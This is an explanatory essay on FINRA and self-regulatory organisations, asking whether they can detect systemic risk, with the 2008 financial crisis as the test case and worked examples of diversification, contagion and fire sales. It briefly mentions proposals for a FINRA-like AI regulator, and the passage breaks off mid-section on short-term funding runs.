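# Are self-regulatory organisations designed to detect systemic risk? The 2008 financial crisis as a test case, with lessons for AI oversight

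## What are self-regulatory organisations and systemic risk?

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules for the industry's firms, usually under a government agency. In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for American brokerage firms, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By September, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body of the same type, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

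Most of FINRA's daily work is checking individual firms, for example whether a broker keeps proper books or has cheated a customer. Systemic risk, by contrast, is the risk that many parts of a system fail together and harm people outside it. The financial crisis of 2008 is the most damaging recent American case. FINRA's two predecessors supervised Wall Street's brokers while that risk grew, so the crisis is a fair test of the self-regulatory model.

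### How FINRA works

American stock exchanges policed their own members long before Congress regulated them. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let them continue under the supervision of a new government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dealers who traded away from the exchanges, "over the counter", had no equivalent self-regulatory body. An industry code that President Roosevelt approved in 1934 covered them briefly, but it lost its legal force when the Supreme Court struck down the statute behind it (Peirce, 2015, *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*). The SEC and the industry then persuaded Congress to pass the Maloney Act of 1938, which let any association of brokers or dealers register with the SEC if its rules gave members fair representation, divided dues equitably, worked to prevent fraud and protected investors. One association, the National Association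 of Securities Dealers (NASD), applied, and the SEC approved it in 1939.

NASD membership was voluntary at first. From 1964 the SEC could supervise the firms that stayed outside, and its staff were inspecting about 600 of them when it concluded that this was a poor use of its resources. Congress ended the programme in 1983 and made membership compulsory. In July 2007 the NASD and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange merged their supervision of firms to form FINRA. Until then, about 180 firms had answered to both bodies, with two rulebooks and two sets of inspections. A broker-dealer, meaning a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, must now belong to FINRA if it wants to deal with the public. Burton (2017) notes in *Reforming FINRA* that a firm that loses its membership therefore may not do business.

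FINRA is a not-for-profit company registered in Delaware. Its chief executive told Congress that it examined nearly 3,400 firms at no cost to taxpayers (Cook, 2023, *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Capital Markets*). In 2025, 639,723 people who worked for those firms were registered with FINRA, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth*.

Members' fees supply most of FINRA's money. One large charge, the Gross Income Assessment, is based on each firm's revenue, and another, the Trading Activity Fee, rises with trading volume. FINRA's income therefore grows with its members' business. FINRA (2025) budgeted operating revenues of $1,461 million for 2025. In its annual financial report, FINRA (2026) said its operating revenues grew 2.7 percent in 2025, even after it returned $150 million to member firms. Other regulators also hire FINRA to do work for them, which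 brings in about $110 million according to its budget summary (FINRA, 2026). FINRA leaves fines out of its budget forecasts, but Peirce observes that they pay for capital projects, which gives the organisation some reason to impose them.

FINRA drafts new rules and files them with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. Since 1975 the SEC has also had the power to rewrite an SRO's rules. When a firm contests a FINRA charge, a panel of one professional hearing officer and two people from the industry hears the case. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. FINRA cannot sue to collect a fine, but it has little need to because it can bar from the industry anyone who refuses to pay.

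The SEC also inspects FINRA itself, carrying out more than 40 inspections and reviews a year by Cook's count. But Peirce cites a 2012 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the SEC reviewed some of FINRA's programmes regularly and others hardly or not at all.

At the end of 2014, FINRA's board had 24 seats. Industry governors, who represented small, midsize and large firms and a few special trades, held ten. Public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or dealer, held thirteen, and the chief executive held the last. FINRA's bylaws require public governors to outnumber industry governors, and the government appoints none of the board's members.

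Cook told Congress that FINRA does not regulate broker-dealers' affiliates, nor banks, insurers or investment funds. This limit matters a good deal for the 2008 case because a broker-dealer is often a single subsidiary of a larger financial group.

### SROs, fee-funded agencies and rating agencies

Watchdogs funded by the industry they oversee have very different powers, but people arguing about the 2008 crisis often treat them all as examples of self-regulation.

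An SRO is a private body whose rules bind its members. Public agencies can also be funded by fees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, charges those banks to fund its operations. The SEC collects fees on securities transactions, although Peirce notes that Congress decides how much of the money it may spend. But these agencies are part of the government. Unlike FINRA, they have politically accountable heads and are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets citizens demand their documents.

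Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's sell opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. Usually the seller of a security pays for its rating, an arrangement called issuer-pays. The agencies do not write rules for their customers and cannot expel them from their trade. They have influence because investors, and sometimes regulators, rely on their ratings to decide what an institution may buy, so economists call them gatekeepers.

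Some bodies are hard to classify. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, is legally a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. The distinction still matters, because one kind of body's failure may not be evidence about another kind. A rating agency that gave its top grade to bad mortgage securities in 2006 is evidence that payment by the seller can distort a judgement, but not that an SRO would have missed the same securities, because rating agencies supervise nobody. The phrase "industry-funded supervisor" covers both FINRA and the Comptroller's office but excludes rating agencies.

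### Is FINRA still self-regulation?

In a paper subtitled *Not Self-Regulation after All*, Hester Peirce, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and later an SEC commissioner, argued that an organisation whose board has a majority from outside the industry is simply a regulator with industry representation. Its members cannot leave and have few ways to influence it, and the public cannot hold it to account as it could an agency. The SEC can cancel FINRA's registration as a last resort, but Peirce thought this threat was not credible because no other body is ready to do FINRA's work. Burton, writing for the Heritage Foundation, reached the same conclusion and counted ten industry seats out of 23 on FINRA's board, or 43 percent.

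Peirce and Burton are plainly right about the votes, but they give less attention to other channels of industry influence. Industry people fill two of the three seats on a disciplinary panel, and Cook described 13 advisory committees with nearly 200 members from inside and outside the industry. Members' fees still fund FINRA. It therefore remains an SRO in the sense that matters here, a private, industry-funded body with binding rules, even if "self" is a poor description of who runs it.

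The objection does change where to look for an explanation of failure. Critics of self-regulation often complain that members run the regulator and go easy on themselves, and the NASD was once a textbook example. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to enforce its rules against dealers on its NASDAQ market, who had coordinated prices and harassed colleagues who refused to take part. The SEC found that these dealers had undue influence over the NASD's regulatory affairs. As part of the settlement, the NASD gave public members a larger role on its board and gave its staff more independence. If control by members were the main reason an SRO overlooks a danger, those reforms should have greatly reduced the problem before the mortgage boom reached its height.

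The reforms leave other possible causes of failure in place. Detecting systemic risk requires a mandate to look for it, reach over the firms that carry it, data that can be combined across firms, and power to act on a warning. A regulator with a wholly public board can lack any of these four conditions.

FINRA was formed at the end of July 2007, days before credit markets began to seize up. The NASD and the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm held its role during the boom years, so it would be unfair to blame FINRA for missing a build-up that was over when it opened.

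### What counts as systemic risk

FINRA was created partly because regulators wanted a wider view of trading, which had spread across many venues. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1 percent in 2005 to 25.1 percent four years later, while most exchanges still monitored only their own floors and a dishonest trader could exploit the gaps between them. The "big picture" that FINRA was meant to supply covered trading and misconduct across markets. A regulator could have all of that information and still know little about whether the financial system was close to breaking down.

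The standard definition of systemic risk dates from after the crisis. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked for guidance on which institutions, markets and instruments matter to the whole system. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). The guidance defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance.

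Both tests exclude some events. A fall in share prices may cause a recession by making households poorer, so that they spend less, without being a systemic event. It becomes one if the losses weaken banks so much that they cut their lending. A bank can also fail, and its shareholders lose everything, without a systemic event if other banks take over its customers.

The definition rests on the economist's idea of a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Each firm weighs its own risk against its own return and has little reason to count what its failure would do to everyone else. The three bodies proposed judging an institution's importance by its size, how easily others could replace its services, and its links to the rest of the system. They added that firms too small to matter individually can matter as a group if they fall into distress at the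 same time. They also said that importance varies with the state of the economy, since even a minor failure may set off a general loss of confidence when the economy is weak. When the three bodies surveyed G20 members in 2009, two years into the crisis, most had no formal definition of systemic importance.

### Firm-level and system-level supervision

Crockett (2000) distinguished between supervising firms and supervising the financial system years before the 2008 crisis, in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech he gave to the world's banking supervisors as head of the BIS. Firm-level, or microprudential, supervision aims to limit the chance that any individual institution fails. System-level, or macroprudential, supervision aims to limit the cost to the economy when significant parts of the system get into trouble together. Crockett compared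 the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor examines each security separately and gives it equal weight, while a macroprudential supervisor is concerned with how the whole portfolio performs.

Suppose two banks each have a one in a hundred chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in ten thousand. If they hold the same assets and borrow in the same way, so that they always fail together, the chance is one in a hundred. An examiner who assesses each bank separately would record the same risk for each bank in both cases. Comparing a bank with its peers does not help either because, as Crockett remarked, the comparison assumes that the average is correct.

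He had two objections to the maxim that the system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound. First, the standard is stricter than necessary, because the occasional failure of a single firm does no great harm and keeps the others careful. Second, meeting it may not be enough, because steps that are prudent for one firm can do damage when all firms take them. A bank that tightens its lending in a recession protects itself, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and their existing loans go bad.

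Crockett suspected that most supervisors still leaned towards the firm-level view. They often had a statutory duty to protect depositors, and their tools were applied to one institution at a time. But he thought the distinction lay in the supervisor's objective and its understanding of how the economy works, since the same inspections and capital rules could serve either aim. On that view, inspecting firms one by one does not prevent an SRO from noticing systemic risk, but somebody has to give it that objective. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, also argued for a stronger system-level orientation and described the shift as already under way. The idea had therefore been published and presented to supervisors well before 2007.

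### The crisis of 2008 in outline

During the housing boom of the early 2000s, American lenders made large numbers of mortgages to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Banks and brokers bundled the loans into securities, sold them around the world and kept many of them. They financed much of what they kept with short-term borrowing, some of which had to be renewed every day. House prices began to fall in 2006 and borrowers began to default. Lenders to the financial firms could not tell who would bear the losses, so they stopped renewing their loans, which was in effect a bank run. The IMF, BIS and FSB date the start of the crisis to August 2007. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of cash within days, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In September the government took control of the two huge mortgage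 finance companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that month, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion. Investors also rushed to withdraw money from money market funds, which they had thought were as safe as cash. In October Congress authorised $700 billion for rescues. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers each owned a broker-dealer that belonged to FINRA, but FINRA had no authority over the parent companies.

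## What is a self-regulatory organisation required to detect?

FINRA, an American securities SRO, is registered under section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. § 78o-3). Under section 15A(b)(6), the SEC can register an association of brokers and dealers only if the association's rules are "designed" to serve certain purposes. The rules must aim to prevent fraud and manipulation, promote fair dealing, remove obstacles to a free and open national market, encourage cooperation among the people who regulate, clear and settle trades, and, "in general, to protect investors and the public interest". The same paragraph forbids rules that fix commissions or regulate matters unrelated to the Act's purposes.

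Most of the list goes back to the U.S. Congress's *Maloney Act* (1938), which also called for safeguards against unreasonable profits and commissions. Neither "financial stability" nor "systemic risk" appears in section 15A, although Congress has amended it often and sometimes in great detail. For instance, an association must have rules about selling securities on military bases and must run a toll-free telephone line for people who want to check a broker's record. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, left the list of purposes unchanged. It added only one paragraph to section 15A, requiring the association to share information about its inspections and enforcement with the board that writes rules for municipal bond dealers.

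The section deals with financial health one firm at a time. FINRA may refuse membership to a broker that fails its standards of financial responsibility. It may also suspend a member at once if the firm is in such difficulty that it cannot continue "with safety to investors, creditors, other members, or the association". The mention of creditors and other members shows that Congress recognised that one broker's collapse can hurt others. But FINRA can use this power only when a particular firm is already in trouble.

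### Does "the public interest" include financial stability?

A defender of FINRA could reply that protecting the public interest includes preventing a financial crisis, and the Exchange Act gives this reply some support. Section 2 (*15 USC 78b*) lists Congress's reasons for regulating securities trading, which include protecting "the national credit" and making the national banking system and the Federal Reserve System more effective. Congress found that manipulation and excessive speculation make credit expand and contract unreasonably, and that they bring on and prolong national emergencies with widespread unemployment. This is close to systemic risk as the IMF, BIS and FSB defined it.

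Courts have limited how broadly "public interest" can be read. In *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the Federal Power Commission could ban job discrimination by the utilities it regulated. The Court agreed that ending discrimination was an important national goal, but held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the statute's purposes. The main purpose of the power and gas statutes was to secure plentiful energy at reasonable prices.

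The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later applied this reasoning to section 15A(b)(6) itself in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1990). The SEC had barred exchanges and associations from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights, and it defended the ban partly as protecting the public interest. The court struck the ban down. It noted that "public interest" comes at the end of a list of more specific standards about how SROs operate, so one would normally read it as covering similar matters. Even without that reading, the court wrote, the phrase is "never an unbounded term".

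The defender's argument survives these rulings, which support it in one respect. Financial stability is much closer to the Exchange Act's stated purposes than job discrimination is to the price of gas, so a FINRA rule that promoted stability would probably withstand a challenge. But the D.C. Circuit warned that a purpose can mean almost anything unless it is tied to the means Congress chose. Section 2 attributes emergencies to manipulation and speculation in securities prices, a subject far removed from how banks fund their mortgage holdings. The larger problem is that although "public interest" may allow FINRA to look for systemic risk, FINRA would break no law by failing to look.

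Congress has written such a purpose into law for futures trading, another self-regulated industry. In December 2000 it added a section to the futures statute, *Findings and purpose* (2023) in the U.S. Code, which relies on "a system of effective self-regulation" and includes "the avoidance of systemic risk" among its aims. A general statement of purpose does not oblige any particular SRO to act, so it is weak evidence about how futures regulators behave, but it does suggest that self-regulation and a concern for the whole system are legally compatible. The electricity industry is a stronger example, since Congress requires the body that sets the grid's reliability standards to assess the grid as a whole.

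### What FINRA's tools measure

If Crockett was right that the same tools can serve either kind of supervision, an SRO with no duty to look for systemic risk might still have the tools to detect it.

FINRA's basic tool is the examination, in which staff check whether one member is following FINRA's and the SEC's rules. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms (Cook, *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*, late 2025). Staff screen new firms before admitting them and monitor existing ones between examinations. In 2021 and 2022 FINRA also introduced rules that use numerical thresholds to identify firms and brokers with a history of misconduct. For firms, this involves comparing each one with its peers, which is a sensible way to find a rogue firm but cannot detect a danger that all the peers share.

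Examinations would reveal more about a system if FINRA asked many firms the same question and combined the answers, and it does some of this. Its oversight report for 2027 has a new section on particular products, including private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds instead of banks. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that reviews in 2025 and 2026 found uneven supervision, vague procedures and inconsistent disclosure of how the funds value their holdings. FINRA suggested that a senior employee approve each customer's purchase and that firms monitor the funds' debts and delinquency rates.

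In the second quarter of 2026, investors in one large fund, Blackstone Private Credit Fund, asked to withdraw roughly 10 percent of its shares, about twice what such funds usually allow. A system-level supervisor would want to know who lends to these funds and what the funds would have to sell if the withdrawals continued. The practices Almazora lists concern whether brokers sell the funds properly.

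The net capital rule, SEC Rule 15c3-1, is the tool that addresses failure most directly. It protects customers and creditors from losses when a firm fails, as FINRA's *Net Capital* explains. Net capital is roughly what a firm owns, minus what it owes, minus anything it could not sell quickly, minus a "haircut", a percentage taken off the value of its securities in case their price falls before it can sell them. A firm must stay above its minimum at all times, including during the trading day, according to FINRA's *Net Capital Requirements for Brokers or Dealers*. The minimum is the larger of two amounts, one based on a financial ratio and the other on the firm's activities. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the second amount at $250,000 for most firms that carry customer accounts. A firm that falls below its minimum must notify FINRA and the SEC.

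A hypothetical firm has a minimum of $1 million and a haircut of 6 percent on its securities. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| | At the start | After securities fall 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Securities | 100 | 96 |
| Offices and equipment | 5 | 5 |
| Debts | −90 | −90 |
| **Net worth** | **15** | **11** |
| Deduct offices and equipment | −5 | −5 |
| Deduct haircut | −6 | −5.76 |
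| **Net capital** | **4** | **0.24** |

The firm starts with four times the capital it needs, and a 4 percent fall in prices puts it in breach. The calculation doesn't depend on any other firm, so the haircut is the same whether one broker holds these securities or fifty do. With fifty identical brokers, FINRA would receive fifty satisfactory reports and then, after the fall, fifty notices of a shortfall. Because every member files these reports, FINRA's staff could add them up before the fall and look for a common holding. But the total would leave out the holdings of the brokers' parent companies and of every bank, insurer and fund.

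Trading surveillance is broader, and FINRA has expanded it greatly since 2008. FINRA monitors its members' trades wherever they make them. Under contract, it also monitors trading across markets for 26 SROs that operate 35 stock and options exchanges. By Cook's count, the markets generate hundreds of billions of events a day, which algorithms search for signs of fraud, manipulation and other misconduct. Cook told Congress that the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database of orders and trades, helps FINRA and the SEC reconstruct what happened in a volatile market. A separate reporting system covers bonds, including securities made from mortgages and other loans.

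This is the only FINRA tool that covers whole markets at once. With different algorithms, FINRA could probably use it to look for signs of strain, such as many firms selling the same bond on the same day. But its trade records do not directly show how much of a bond each firm still holds, or whether the firm borrowed overnight to pay for it. In 2008, those facts mattered more than who had traded dishonestly.

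Complaints are a smaller source of information. Investors file more than 10,000 a year with FINRA. Each one concerns a particular firm or broker, although a cluster of complaints about one product can reveal a wider problem. But customers tend to complain after they have lost money, and systemic risk often builds up while prices are rising and customers are content. Many of the people a crisis hurts, such as workers whose employer can no longer borrow, were never a broker's customers.

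When FINRA disciplines a member, Section 15A(h) requires it to bring specific charges and, if it imposes a penalty, to identify the conduct and the provision it violated. A firm that holds a lawful amount of a lawful security and finances it lawfully has not violated any provision, even if a hundred other firms have done the same and the combination is dangerous.

### Liquidity reporting since the crisis

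The closest FINRA comes to monitoring systemic risk is the Supplemental Liquidity Schedule, a monthly report in which larger brokers describe how they fund themselves. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2021), FINRA cited the funding stress of 2008 as a reason for collecting this information. It had published an earlier draft in January 2018, and the first reports were due on 4 May 2022 (*Regulatory Notice 21-31*), fourteen years after Bear Stearns ran out of cash.

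A firm that carries customer accounts must file if it owes customers at least $25 million in cash that they can withdraw on demand. Any member must file if it has at least $1 billion outstanding in bank loans, securities loans and repurchase agreements (repos, which are short-term loans secured on securities). FINRA expected 85 to 100 firms to meet either test. These firms report their repos, securities lending, bank credit lines, available collateral, margin loans, deposits at clearing organisations and the collateral they exchange on privately settled derivatives.

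Much of this information would have been useful to a supervisor of Bear Stearns. FINRA also chose the firms partly for the damage that their funding problems could do to customers, counterparties and markets, which is a system-level criterion. But it plans to use the information in a more conventional way, to distinguish firms that have similar balance sheets but differ in how easily they could lose their funding. The SEC gave the same reason in its approval order, also in the Federal Register (2021), and added that the schedule would help it and FINRA anticipate the risks that member firms may face under stress. A system-level supervisor would compare the same reports to find what the firms had in common.

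A change to the 2018 draft made that harder. FINRA had wanted each firm to name its five largest counterparties in certain categories. Vining Sparks, a brokerage firm, objected that this could breach confidentiality, so FINRA agreed to accept the type of counterparty instead. FINRA argued that the type is enough to understand a firm's own liquidity, and that it can always ask for more detail. This is reasonable for supervising individual firms, but if twenty firms report that their largest lender is "a bank", FINRA cannot tell from the schedules whether they depend on twenty banks or on one.

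FINRA had also proposed that firms report certain warning signs of a funding problem within 48 hours. Vining Sparks and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, the brokers' trade group, called this complex and burdensome, and FINRA left the requirement out of the 2021 proposal while it considered the matter further. The remaining requirement is a monthly report of the firm's position on the last business day, due within 24 business days after the month ends. If a firm's lenders began to leave on 1 April, the first report to show it would not be due until early June. In 2008 Bear Stearns went from apparent health to rescue in much less time than that.

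By 2023 FINRA was also seeking comment on a possible rule that would require some firms to run stress tests and keep emergency funding plans. These measures improve the supervision of individual brokers and produce information that could help someone study the system. They do not amount to system-level supervision, because FINRA collects the information to judge whether each member can fund itself.

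### The four conditions of detection

A regulator can sometimes notice a danger that nobody told it to look for, as when an examiner sees the same odd security at five firms and asks why. A mandate is meant to make such detection reliable. Searching for systemic risk usually turns up nothing, and it takes skilled staff away from work with visible results, such as recovering a customer's money. Without a mandate to search, an organisation with a limited budget will tend to put its people on work where it has to answer for failure. A mandate also gives Congress and the supervising agency grounds to ask what the search found. FINRA has no such mandate, because it is permitted to look for systemic risk but not required to.

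A regulator's reach matters because a danger can lie mostly outside the firms it supervises. FINRA covers almost every broker-dealer that serves the public, but it cannot extend its coverage to other firms on its own initiative, because section 15A(g) requires it to refuse membership to anyone who is not a registered broker or dealer. It can require people who want to be associated with a member to supply information about their dealings with that member. FINRA might learn from this what a broker owes an affiliate, but not whether the affiliate is financially sound.

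The limit affects ordinary business too. Cook told Congress that the SEC had appropriately taken the lead on brokers' use of apps and digital prompts to encourage customers to trade, because it could look across both brokers and investment advisers. The Federal Reserve has a wider view of large banking groups than FINRA does. About a quarter of the firms that file FINRA's liquidity schedule belong to such groups, which already send the Federal Reserve similar information at the holding-company level. FINRA can reach only one part of the financial system, so it fails this condition for the system as a whole.

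Even a regulator with authority over every firm would need data that it could combine. Information about one bank alone cannot show whether it is likely to fail together with another. The supervisor has to know who lends to each bank, and to compare the two banks' assets and lenders on the same date, using the same definitions. FINRA partly meets these requirements. Its liquidity schedule uses common dates and categories, and since 2022 Congress has required it to adopt data standards that are compatible, where feasible, with those of other financial regulators. But it still does not routinely receive the names of important counterparties or figures for the groups to which its members belong.

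A regulator can see a danger without having the power to act on it, but it then protects nobody, and firms may answer its questions less candidly if they know it can do nothing with the answers. FINRA has strong powers over a single firm, including immediate suspension. Its powers over a shared danger are slower and less certain. It can write a rule for all its members, as it did when it set margin requirements for certain forward trades in mortgage-backed securities, which Cook said would help firms deal with unsecured exposures in a very significant market. But the SEC must normally approve such a rule, which may not burden competition more than the Act's purposes justify, and the rule binds only brokers. If the danger lies in banks, insurers or funds, FINRA has to pass its concerns to another authority. Since 2010, an obvious choice has been the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a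 committee of financial regulators that Congress created to watch for threats to the whole system.

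## How can every firm pass inspection while the system grows more fragile?

An examiner could not tell whether Crockett's two banks would fail separately or together. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, offers an explanation of how banks become more likely to fail together even when none of them breaks a rule or takes a foolish risk. When banks diversify, by spreading their money over more kinds of asset, each bank becomes safer. But the banks also become more alike, which makes a crisis in which they all fail at once more likely.

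### Two banks and two assets

A small example, with simpler numbers than Wagner's, shows how this happens. There are two assets. In a given year, each loses nothing with probability 0.80, 16 percent of its value with probability 0.15, and 40 percent with probability 0.05. The losses are independent, so a loss on one asset doesn't change the probability of a loss on the other. A bank fails if it loses 12 percent or more of what it holds.

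Suppose each bank holds a different asset. A loss of 16 or 40 percent makes a bank fail, so each fails with probability 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Both fail with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − (0.80 × 0.80) = 0.36.

Now suppose the banks swap half their holdings, so that each has half its money in each asset. A bank's loss is then the average of the losses on the two assets.

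| Losses on the two assets | Probability | Each bank's loss | Do the banks fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loses anything | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 | 0% | No |
| One loses 16%, the other nothing | 2 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.24 | 8% | No |
| One loses 40%, the other nothing | 2 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.08 | 20% | Yes |
| Both lose 16% | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 16% | Yes |
| One loses 16%, the other 40% | 2 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 28% | Yes |
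| Both lose 40% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 40% | Yes |

The probabilities in the four fatal rows add up to 0.12, so each bank now has a 12 percent chance of failing. Because the banks hold the same portfolio, they always fail together, so the chance of joint failure is also 12 percent.

A firm-level examiner would see each bank's chance of failure fall from 20 percent to 12 percent and would report an improvement at both. Someone watching the whole system would see the chance of both banks failing triple, from 4 percent to 12 percent. The increase comes entirely from the third row of the table, where one asset loses 40 percent and the other loses nothing. Only one specialised bank fails in that case, but both diversified banks fail because each loses 20 percent, which is still fatal.

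Diversification may still be the better choice, because it also lowers the chance of at least one failure from 36 percent to 12 percent. The answer depends on how much worse a joint failure is than a single one. Suppose a single failure costs 1 unit and a joint failure costs *C* units. Specialised banks have exactly one failure with probability 0.32 and two with probability 0.04, so their expected cost is 0.32 + 0.04*C*. Diversified banks fail only together, with probability 0.12, so their expected cost is 0.12*C*. Diversification therefore lowers the expected cost only if a joint failure costs less than four times as much as a single one. It lowers the expected cost from 0.40 to 0.24 if *C* is 2, but raises it from 0.72 to 1.20 if *C* is 10.

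There are good reasons to think *C* is well above 2. Healthy rivals can absorb one failed bank. But when many fail together, few healthy rivals are left and businesses struggle to borrow, as Wagner (2009) points out in *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation*. No examiner could find *C* in either bank's books, because it depends on the state of all the other banks.

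*How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) restates Wagner's own model, in which each asset's final value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. A bank fails if its portfolio is worth less than a fixed threshold. If the threshold is a fifth of the maximum, specialised banks again fail with probability 20 percent each and 4 percent together, while banks that split their money evenly fail with probability 8 percent, always together. If each bank moves only a quarter of its money into the other's asset, its own chance of failure falls to about 10.7 percent and the chance of joint failure rises to about 5.3 percent. Most of the gain in individual safety therefore comes from moving the first quarter. Going on to an even split lowers each bank's chance of failure by another 2.7 percentage points and raises the chance of joint failure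 by the same amount.

Cadenas and his co-authors accept this mathematics but dispute the conclusion. They note that banks and regulators usually judge risk by "value at risk", the loss that a firm should exceed only with some small probability, such as 5 percent. By that measure, they find that diversification generally reduces the risk of each bank and of the system. But they measure the system's risk by adding the two banks' positions together, as if one bank's profits could cover the other's losses. A healthy bank has no duty to pay a failed rival's debts, so their finding is a weak reason to stop worrying about joint failure. It better explains why supervisors who relied on value at risk would have found diversification reassuring.

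*Suffocating Fire Sales* (2020) offers a stronger reply by modelling many institutions and varying diversification and similarity separately. In the model, spreading each institution's money over more assets reduces the capital the system needs to withstand a shock, while making portfolios more alike increases it. In a well-capitalised system, diversification may therefore help to absorb small shocks. This narrows Wagner's warning but doesn't refute it, because banks that diversify across the same few markets will become alike. A supervisor has to compare portfolios across banks to know which effect is larger.

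### Losses passed between firms

Even firms that own different assets can fail together if they owe each other money. Suppose three banks each have $100 million in assets. Bank A has $5 million in capital (assets minus debts), Bank B has $6 million and Bank C has $9 million. B has lent $20 million to A, and C has lent $20 million to B.

Suppose that a failed bank's lenders recover only 60 percent of their money, because bankruptcy is slow and expensive. A loses $6 million on mortgages and fails. B loses $8 million on its loan to A, which is more than its capital, so it also fails. C, which owns no mortgages and has never dealt with A, then loses $8 million on its loan to B and survives with $1 million of capital.

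Before the losses, an examiner at C would have found a loan to a solvent bank. To see the danger, the examiner would have needed to know what B had lent to A and how A had invested the money. This requires a list of who owes how much to whom, along with each firm's capital. Each bank has its own line of that list. A central bank or banking supervisor could demand the lines from all its banks and combine them, but it would still need help from other regulators to include brokers, insurers and funds.

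Supervisors often lack the full list. *A dynamic approach merging network theory and credit risk techniques* notes that data on loans between individual banks are usually unavailable. Its model infers a plausible network from each bank's total lending to and borrowing from the others, and the results depend only weakly on which network is used. These totals may therefore be enough to roughly estimate the system's resilience, though C's examiner could not learn from them that B's money had gone to A.

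*Default cascades* (Battiston, Delli Gatti and colleagues, 2012) reports that stress tests before the crisis found that a single default rarely set off a domino effect. The example suggests why. If B had lent A only $5 million, B would have lost $2 million and the chain would have stopped there. The crisis cast doubt on this result, partly because loans between banks are only one route by which losses spread. *Systemic Risk* (2019), a review of network models, cites evidence that shared assets matter more than direct loans in real financial systems. A supervisor could therefore have correctly found little risk of a domino effect and still have missed the larger danger from shared assets.

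### Forced sales

Shared assets are especially dangerous when firms have bought them with borrowed money. Lenders and regulators usually limit a firm's assets to a multiple of its capital. Suppose the limit is ten times capital, and a firm holds $100 million of securities and owes $90 million. Its capital is $10 million, so it is at the limit but still complies.

If the securities fall by 2 percent, they are worth $98 million and the firm's capital is $8 million. It may now hold only $80 million of securities, so it must sell $18 million, almost a fifth of its portfolio, and use the money to repay debt.

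Suppose that every $18 million of sales lowers the price by 0.1 percent. One firm's sales barely move the price, but if twenty such firms hold the same securities, together they sell $360 million and the price drops by another 2 percent. Each firm's remaining $80 million is now worth $78.4 million, its capital is $6.4 million, and it must sell a further $14.4 million. These sales lower the price by another 1.6 percent, leaving each firm with about $5.4 million of capital, little more than half what it started with. This assumes, generously, that the firms finish each round of selling before the price moves.

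An examiner who visited any of the twenty beforehand would have found a firm within its limit, with a sensible plan to sell $18 million if prices fell by 2 percent. The plan would have worked for one firm, but Wagner gives two reasons why it fails for many. Buyers may have limited cash, and they may want a lower price before they take on more of the same risk. *CoVaR*, by Adrian and Brunnermeier, adds that forced sales make prices more volatile, which leads lenders to demand more collateral from every borrower, causing more sales. Adrian and Brunnermeier consider such indirect effects larger than those that run through contracts between firms.

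To foresee this danger, a supervisor needs to know how much of each security every firm holds, how much it has borrowed against its holdings, and how much outside buyers could absorb. In the United States, several authorities could each collect part of this information. FINRA and the SEC can question brokers, the SEC can question investment funds, banking agencies can question banks, and state regulators can question insurers. Somebody would have to combine the firms' answers to work out how much twenty firms would have to sell in total.

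Haldane and May write in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that the increasingly elaborate financial instruments of the years before the crisis were meant to improve returns for individual institutions at little apparent risk. They say people gave "essentially no attention" to the instruments' possible effect on the stability of the whole system. Firm-level inspection could not easily correct this, because an instrument that lowered one firm's measured risk would look like good management.

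### Runs on short-term funding

A firm can also fail because its lenders stop lending, even if its assets have lost no value. Suppose a firm has $10 million in cash and $90 million in securities. It owes $60 million in loans that lenders can refuse to renew each morning and $30 million that it need not repay for years. The remaining $10 million is its capital.

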